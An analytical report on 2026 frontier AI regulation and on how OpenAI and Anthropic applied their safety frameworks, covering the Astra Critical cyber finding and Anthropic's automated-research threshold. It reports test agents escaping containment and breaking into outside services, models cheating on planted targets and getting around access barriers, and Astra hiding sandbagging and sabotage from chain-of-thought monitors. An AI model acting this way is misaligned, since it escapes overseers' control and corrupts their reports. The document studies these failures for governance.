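SB 53's duty to comply may not cover the promises that matter most. Anthropic says it handles laws such as SB 53 through separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may therefore fall outside the duty, unless the legal document repeats or refers to it. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to a company that misdescribed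 what it was doing.

To enforce the law, the Attorney General also has to find out that a company has broken its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law provides no systematic way to check, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

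*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) takes a more hopeful view of SB 53, as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design the safeguards because they know most about the technology, while government gains the power to verify their claims. As California puts the law into practice, it still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be. Requiring more detail would close much of the gap between the two invented companies.

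New York and Illinois passed laws that take the same approach as California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach in all three states on the grounds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Illinois adds the most to California's version. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor checking a company against its own framework could discover that a filter promised for launch was missing, but the audit would be much less useful if the framework had never promised one.

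The European Union comes closest to requiring a complete rule. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to define risk levels based mainly on what models can do, or to use another criterion where such levels don't suit the danger. For each level, they must outline the safeguards they would need. They also agree to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. Most companies' own frameworks lack such a fallback once a model is on sale. The Code also lists security objectives, but each company chooses its own misuse safeguards and decides what risk is acceptable.

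Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, whether or not it has signed. The Code is a convenient way to show compliance. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

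The size of the fine matters because a company can compare it with the cost of waiting. The invented company at the start of this section stood to lose $400 million if it held its model back for ten weeks. A $1 million American fine is a quarter of 1% of that. If the company had annual revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, more than the delay would cost. A purely commercial decision-maker would therefore worry about the European penalty but not the American one, although regulators rarely impose the maximum and a public finding against the company could hurt it more than an American fine.

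### Proposals in California and Washington

Laws on frontier AI have so far copied what companies already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that modest rules close to industry practice became law while the most demanding bills failed. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one of those bills, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

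By November 2026 Newsom's position had changed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state, rather than companies, set minimum standards. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom had also recently signed SB 813, on organizations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors. The recommendations are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

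Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes AB 1 as SB 53 with stronger enforcement and "embedded evaluators". The bill would also count recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. These changes would mainly make it easier to check whether companies keep their promises. SB 27 would set part of the response itself. It would limit the share of computing power a company could use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also allow the government to limit how fast capabilities advance.

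Mowshowitz supports both bills, though he says he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable, since a legislature can misjudge future safeguards just as a company can, and a law is usually harder to correct. But a limit that binds all the leading developers largely removes the objection to one company pausing alone, at least where the law applies. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the wider package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans.

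In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with other members in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. One violation that continued for the ten weeks in the invented example could cost up to $70 million, far more than under SB 53 but less than the delay would cost. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a developer when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

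ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for overriding state safeguards. ARI also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Federal law could thus strengthen the penalties for breaking a promise while removing stricter state rules about what companies must promise. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) warns that the draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals. If H.R. 9925 has not become law when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

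## What OpenAI did when its Astra model reached the Critical cyber level

OpenAI has the firmest fallback of the four companies, a rule to halt development when a model reaches Critical. It first had to apply the rule in August 2026, after its tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software by itself. OpenAI paused part of the work on Astra and released the model just under four weeks later with its strongest hacking abilities restricted.

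OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. In July, agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Astra was not one of the models involved.

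### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra being at the Critical level. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. Its best released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at the High level.

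OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also said government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model.

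OpenAI continued work that met the new controls. On 18 August it reported that this included some Astra training and evaluation, but that a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. It gave priority to safety and alignment research.

In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

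On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. It also said that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August. Astra went on sale on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

### The evidence behind the finding

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two zero-days during the test.

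Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

These results clearly go beyond automating familiar attacks. They are weaker evidence for the "many" hardened systems that OpenAI's threshold requires, because the 1 September post describes only one browser, one browser component and one operating system. Astra also had clear limits. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that it solved only 1.3% of a selection of that benchmark's hardest problems.

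A company that wanted to keep the model at High could have used those results to argue for it. OpenAI chose the more burdensome classification, Critical, which counts in favour of its assessment process, although outsiders would struggle to reach the same conclusion from the published tests.

### The terms of release

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version of Astra refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real). OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

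For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts were meant to catch much of what Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky.

OpenAI also monitored whether the released model itself took unauthorized actions. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For API developers, the task ends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate security work, at a time when businesses faced a growing number of AI-assisted attacks.

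The evidence that Astra would stay within its limits was encouraging but incomplete. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier targets in the surrounding test system that a model could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. In another test, models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message during office work. Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. Those barriers mostly protected low-stakes things, and OpenAI ran both tests without its outer safeguards, but 19% is still a high rate for a model with Astra's abilities.

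Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that a test with no failures does not establish that the model will behave reliably elsewhere.

A more serious problem is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

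OpenAI points out that it mostly found this by telling the model to evade, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is a fair defence of the release as long as Astra keeps behaving well. But the monitor is meant to catch the model when it misbehaves, and Astra would then be harder to catch than Sol.

### What the framework required

The table compares OpenAI's main actions with the April 2025 version of the framework, which was then in force. "Allowed" means that OpenAI could have acted differently without violating the framework.

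| What OpenAI did | Relevant text | Required, allowed or devised at the time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Halt development at Critical; add safeguards if a model is "forecasted" to reach it | Required, and the text may demand more | Threshold |
| Wrote the new security controls | A Critical standard, still to be specified | Required in general; OpenAI devised the content | Both |
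| Monitored all of Astra's work with tools | Monitoring is one example of a High safeguard | Devised, to meet a general duty | Threshold |
| Announced the doubt on 7 August | Publish results for major deployments | Allowed, since Astra was not yet on sale | Threshold |
| Invited outside testers | Use them if deeper testing seems warranted and is "available and feasible" | Depends on OpenAI's judgement | Threshold |
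| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Review safeguards that seem not to be working | Allowed | Break-in |
| Held its largest run until 28 August | Add safeguards if a model is forecast to reach Critical | Arguably required | Both |
| Limited the strongest cyber functions to testers | Restricting access to trusted users is one possible safeguard | Allowed, as one way to reach a required result | Threshold |

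The first row is the most important. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company's plan on 7 August as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. That plan fell short of a halt, and some Astra training continued through August.

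OpenAI has two possible defences. It could argue that the halt applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and that in August it merely suspected Astra had. It would still have needed the extra safeguards, which it requires for any model it expects to reach that level, but not a complete stop. Or it could argue that it had specified a Critical standard when it listed the new controls on 7 August, which would have ended the halt on the day it began. The second defence is weaker because eleven days later OpenAI had only started to implement the requirements it described, and it still wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting the largest run.

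The first defence fits the text better, but it reveals a loophole. The halt clearly applies only when a company has found a model to be Critical and has not yet made it safe enough. OpenAI was never publicly in that position, because it confirmed that Astra was Critical on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient. The further testing may well have needed those 25 days. But another company could deliberately delay its finding until its safeguards were ready, and so never halt. A rule that applied the halt as soon as a company could not rule out Critical would remove that option.

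For release, the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as it does at High. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice, but outsiders still cannot tell whether refusing 91.5% of jailbreak attempts met the standard.

### What the break-in caused and what the threshold caused

OpenAI's August post gives both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. Its later accounts separate the two more clearly. The 1 September post ties the two-week training pause to the break-in and adds that the pause covered some of Astra's own training. The system card gives the same order of events, in which OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing because of the break-in and soon afterwards strengthened them again because of Astra.

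Independent reporting supports this. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. OpenAI would probably have paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks even without a capability threshold, so that pause, its most widely reported concession, is poor evidence that thresholds work.

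The threshold is more likely to explain the measures aimed at Astra in particular, because Astra had no part in the break-in and OpenAI would have had less reason to single it out without the threshold. On 7 August OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to all of the model's work with tools. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and added alignment tests that Astra had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding assistant. OpenAI restricted the model's release because of the same finding that Astra had reached the Critical level.

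OpenAI held back the large training run until it had made the training environment more secure, in response to both Astra's hacking ability and the break-in. The run was intended for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI could expect to be at least as good at hacking, and the break-in had exposed a weakness in the environment's security. Axios reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach.

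The break-in also exposed a gap in the framework. At the High level, the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned cyber model only before "large-scale internal deployment". The July agents were still being evaluated, and a company has to weaken some safeguards during an evaluation to see what a model can do.

### How much warning OpenAI had

OpenAI has not said when its staff began using Astra. The company was already training the model when it paused work after the July break-in, and by 7 August it was using Astra in enough internal activities to pause some and continue others. So Astra had been running inside the company, probably for weeks, before anyone concluded that it might be Critical. During that time OpenAI's monitoring focused on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

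The safeguards for a Critical model were not ready either. The framework's appendix contains detailed examples for High but none for Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted in 2025 that OpenAI "hasn't yet figured out" its response to Critical capabilities.

OpenAI could build on its High safeguards, which it had improved with each release since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High for cyber. It had also had six months' warning that a model might reach Critical, the next level up, and its framework committed it to begin work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI either did not expect Astra to improve so much, or expected this and had not finished preparing.

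The case gives a rough idea of how early an alert would have to come next time. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first public doubt to safeguards that it considered sufficient. With full tests every 30 days, the alert would have to allow for 55 days of progress:

30 days between tests + 25 days to prepare = 55 days

The real figure is higher, because some of the security work had begun after the break-in. An alert that early would produce more false alarms, and staff would sometimes spend weeks preparing for a model that turned out to reach only the High level. That seems a small burden compared with interrupting the company's main training runs.

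### How outsiders judged the response

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of its cyber abilities. No American law required OpenAI to tell the government about its plans, and a White House official said it had done so voluntarily. The company found a problem, announced it within a day and accepted a delay, whatever the faults in the framework's wording.

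The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described the case as the framework "biting", but argued that the norm was fragile because there was no referee and commercial pressure might end the pause. It also compared the pause to OpenAI's earlier precautions on biology, but the comparison is loose because biological capability had reached only High, a level for which OpenAI already had a list of safeguards.

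The prediction about commercial pressure is hard to check. The pause ended quickly, but that could equally be because the engineers worked fast. OpenAI had also never announced a launch date for Astra, so outsiders don't know how many weeks of sales it gave up.

Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Axios also noted that neither company was stopping, and that the leading developers had settled on the milder word "pacing".

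There was also a dispute about who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. This matters because the framework leaves so much to judgement that its results depend heavily on who applies it.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI also committed in the framework to review it at least once a year. Any review in spring 2026, shortly after the first High cyber model, would have been a natural time to fill in the Critical row.

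On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, with help from outside organizations, to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. The revision would address the main lesson of July, that a model can do damage well before anyone proposes to release it. In late September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By early December it had apparently published no replacement for the Critical row, so the same unfinished rule would apply to a second Critical model.

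OpenAI restarted its large training run three weeks after the first Astra announcement, although on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own containment before it resumed frontier training under stronger defences. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for such weaknesses, but less reassuring that some remained after it had spent the summer removing them.

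*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted news summary published on 1 December 2026, describes an OpenAI plan that would require all leading developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which got worse with Astra. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone is at a competitive disadvantage, and cites its own pause as an example. It has not yet proposed where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

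## What Anthropic did when it met its automated-research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, meaning that it expected AI to double the pace at which its models improve. Anthropic had no particular model to hold back, whereas OpenAI had been able to isolate Astra. Anthropic's policy called for research, logging, tests and reports in response, but not a halt. On 30 November, the company disclosed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one, apparently for reasons other than the threshold.

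### How "less than a factor of 2" became 1.97

Anthropic and its main outside reviewer, METR, had disagreed about the evidence since the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report and accepted that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had cited a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

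That possibility had become the main question by 14 August, when Anthropic published its second Risk Report. The company rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

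The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic also wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

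The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the figure had been 1.2 instead of 1.97. A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Both views are consistent with, for example, a 30% probability that they had. Under a rule that applied whenever a company could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would probably have had to respond in July.

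### METR's measurement of the acceleration

METR published a broader study on the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. The table shows the main estimates, as Brinsa reports them.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it measures |
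|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from the private Risk Report | 1.97 times | One of Anthropic's leading indicators |
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same scores |
| Judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them | Progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
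| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | About 12 times | How much faster people felt they did their own work |

METR's factor of two differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with an earlier average, while the policy also requires progress to be twice the fastest rate sustained without significant help from AI. For example, if scores used to rise 10 points a year on average and 12 a year in the best period, a new rate of 20 would be twice the average but only 1.67 times the best earlier rate. METR warned that relatively slow progress before late 2025 might exaggerate the change.

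The evidence on the other parts of the test is stronger. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. But the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

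The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The scores of newer, unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. To double overall progress without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. In a simple economic model, researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments contribute equally:

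rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power stays the same, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up:

2² = 4 and 3² = 9, so between 4 and 9 times as much labour

Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up staff reported, but the match is weak support for either number, because staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program and Cotra's result would change a lot if experiments mattered more than labour.

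### How the company could meet the threshold when its newest model had not

Anthropic announced its finding through its share prospectus, the document a company files before it sells stock to the public. Zinner traces how the relevant passage changed:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
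| 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | The company had met the threshold |

In the final version, Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also removed its statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

The statements of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because the first is about one model and the second is about the company. Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice the old rate. For instance, if progress ran at 1.8 times the old rate and Anthropic expected its next two models to raise that to 2.3, it would have met the threshold even though no existing model had doubled the rate. Anthropic did not meet the threshold by the other route, a model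 that could replace all of its researchers, and wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so.

Counting forecasts is sensible because benchmark scores confirm a doubling only after the faster research has happened, and Anthropic admitted that it had recognized an earlier acceleration too late. But forecasts in this field are often wrong. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

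The prospectus was also an odd place to disclose the finding. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 11 November the newest items on Anthropic's *Announcements* page were the marketing of the share sale and the release of the new Claude models. Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to be frank in the prospectus, since companies can be liable for misleading investors in one. Its safety policy did not clearly require prompt publication, because the 30-day deadline for a new risk analysis applies when a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risk, and this finding was about future models.

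### Which of the planned measures were ready

Anthropic tracks most of its plans for automated research in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The table compares the five measures in the policy with their status in early December.

| Measure in the policy | Status | What Anthropic had done |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | First two projects done on 30 September; follow-up work undated | Built a prototype of research under extreme security, and a way to check that outputs come from the right model |
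| Logging and review of critical AI development | Under way, due 1 January 2027 | Not reported |
| Systematic alignment assessments | Continuing, but undated since 19 October | Published assessments with its models and retired the goal "in its current form" |
| Stronger internal testing of safeguards | Done on 6 October | Built an automated system that finds jailbreaks |
| Externally reviewed Risk Reports | Done for August; next report due by about mid-February 2027 | Gave METR the private version of the August report |

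The testing goal has the clearest result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports how the automated system compared with people who had earned rewards for breaking the company's biological-weapons filters. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters, the system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. It took one to two days, while people had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished almost three months early. However, the comparison covers misuse by outsiders and does not show that Anthropic could stop one of its own models from sabotaging research.

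The security research produced less than first planned. The prototype was supposed to include physical security controls, but Anthropic mostly tested how much its researchers' productivity would suffer. It had postponed the first phase from May to September, and meanwhile became sceptical that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within one or two years. It has since begun using some of the necessary controls. The second project checks whether an attacker has secretly altered a model after training. In the process, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, which has caught one harmless fault.

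Anthropic retired its alignment goal after meeting only part of it. It had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it intended. It had also checked samples of its training data for conflict with Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. These checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped doing them routinely. Stopping them may be a reasonable way to save staff time, but retiring the goal leaves Anthropic with no dated goal for alignment just as AI takes over more of the research.

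The unfinished "eyes on everything" logging system matters most at this threshold. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it might lose sight of parts of its own research as AI did more of it. It had expected to complete most of the Roadmap by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought might happen as early as the start of 2027. But it met the threshold 52 days before the logging system was due.

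These steps do not bring Anthropic up to the stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry, and meeting the threshold did not require it to adopt that standard. The company's largest security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of improvements by 1 July 2027.

### What Anthropic paused in November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The pause does not cover models already on sale, including those released three weeks earlier, because they are not new.

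Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay could last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

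Neither Lotz nor Nolan reports that Amodei gave the threshold as a reason for the company's actions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead presents those actions as a demonstration of five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The threshold is meant to detect the beginning of the same process, but Anthropic has not publicly connected the threshold to the speed limit.

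The announced delay applies to pretraining one model, not to all training or internal use. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic expects staff to keep using advanced models internally, but under a separate new rule it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

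A release pause by itself does little about automated research, because the danger comes from models used inside the company. It could even free up computing power for research if staff use the chips that would have served customers. The 14-day wait addresses that danger more directly, but it is short. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, the wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for about 12% of the time before the next one. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, which would be 50% to 75% of that time.

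The training delay is larger. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company whose progress runs at exactly twice the old rate, losing six weeks altogether would leave 46 weeks of work in the year:

46 × 2 ÷ 52 = 1.77 times the old rate

A complete six-week stop would therefore bring the year's progress back below a doubling. The actual effect will be much smaller, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models while they wait to start pretraining.

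Anthropic's policy probably did not require the delay. The surviving part of its old pause pledge applies when the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei's description of the race suggests he does not think Anthropic has that lead.

Anthropic has not added the new measures to its policy. It updated its policy page on 2 December, but the version in force was still 3.4, from July. Amodei hopes to formalize the measures over time. Until then, Anthropic could end the release pause or drop the 14-day wait without violating its written policy.

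### What outsiders could check

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company made the redactions out of concern that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is fair at this threshold, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the danger worse. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

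Anthropic based its finding on forecasts, and the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Outsiders can therefore examine the public benchmark trend, which is consistent with a doubling, but not the evidence that Anthropic says was decisive. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the study at all, and wants Congress to demand the full version.

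Reviewers' terms have improved since the summer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the August report, was based on that report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. For the study of acceleration, METR had far more data and the right to reveal where redactions affected its conclusions. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

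Verifying the November measures requires such access. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, but not when pretraining begins or whether staff observe the 14-day wait. Anthropic has not published a standard for the security and alignment work it wants to finish by January, so when it starts training, the public will not know whether the work succeeded or the company decided it had waited long enough.

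Anthropic sometimes discloses things that reflect badly on it. In August it revealed that a gap in one of its biological and chemical safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the company's risk reports but came to value them because they included alarming information that Anthropic did not have to publish.

### What the threshold changed

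The 10 November finding had little visible effect on Anthropic's plans. The company had set its main security, testing and alignment goals in February, and on 24 November the Roadmap still listed the same goals as on 19 October. In the prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

The threshold probably influenced Anthropic more before the company met it than after. Anthropic set the Roadmap goals partly to prepare for automated research, and says that publishing them helps departments coordinate. It might have built the jailbreak-finding system anyway, since the system also protects against biological misuse. But it would have had less reason to build a log of all critical AI development if it hadn't expected AI to do much of that work soon.

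The threshold also gave Anthropic and its critics, METR and Cotra, a shared definition to use when they disagreed about whether progress had doubled. Without it, Anthropic could have told investors that AI was speeding up its research and not said by how much. Anthropic would probably have mentioned the risk in its prospectus anyway, but it could not have reported that it had crossed a threshold it had set in advance.

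The November pause is harder to attribute to the threshold. The pause became public 20 days after the finding, and the delayed training was due to start the same month, so the finding may well have influenced the decision. But Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, and Anthropic was also under pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition had declared it was not a safe AI lab. By the end of November, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

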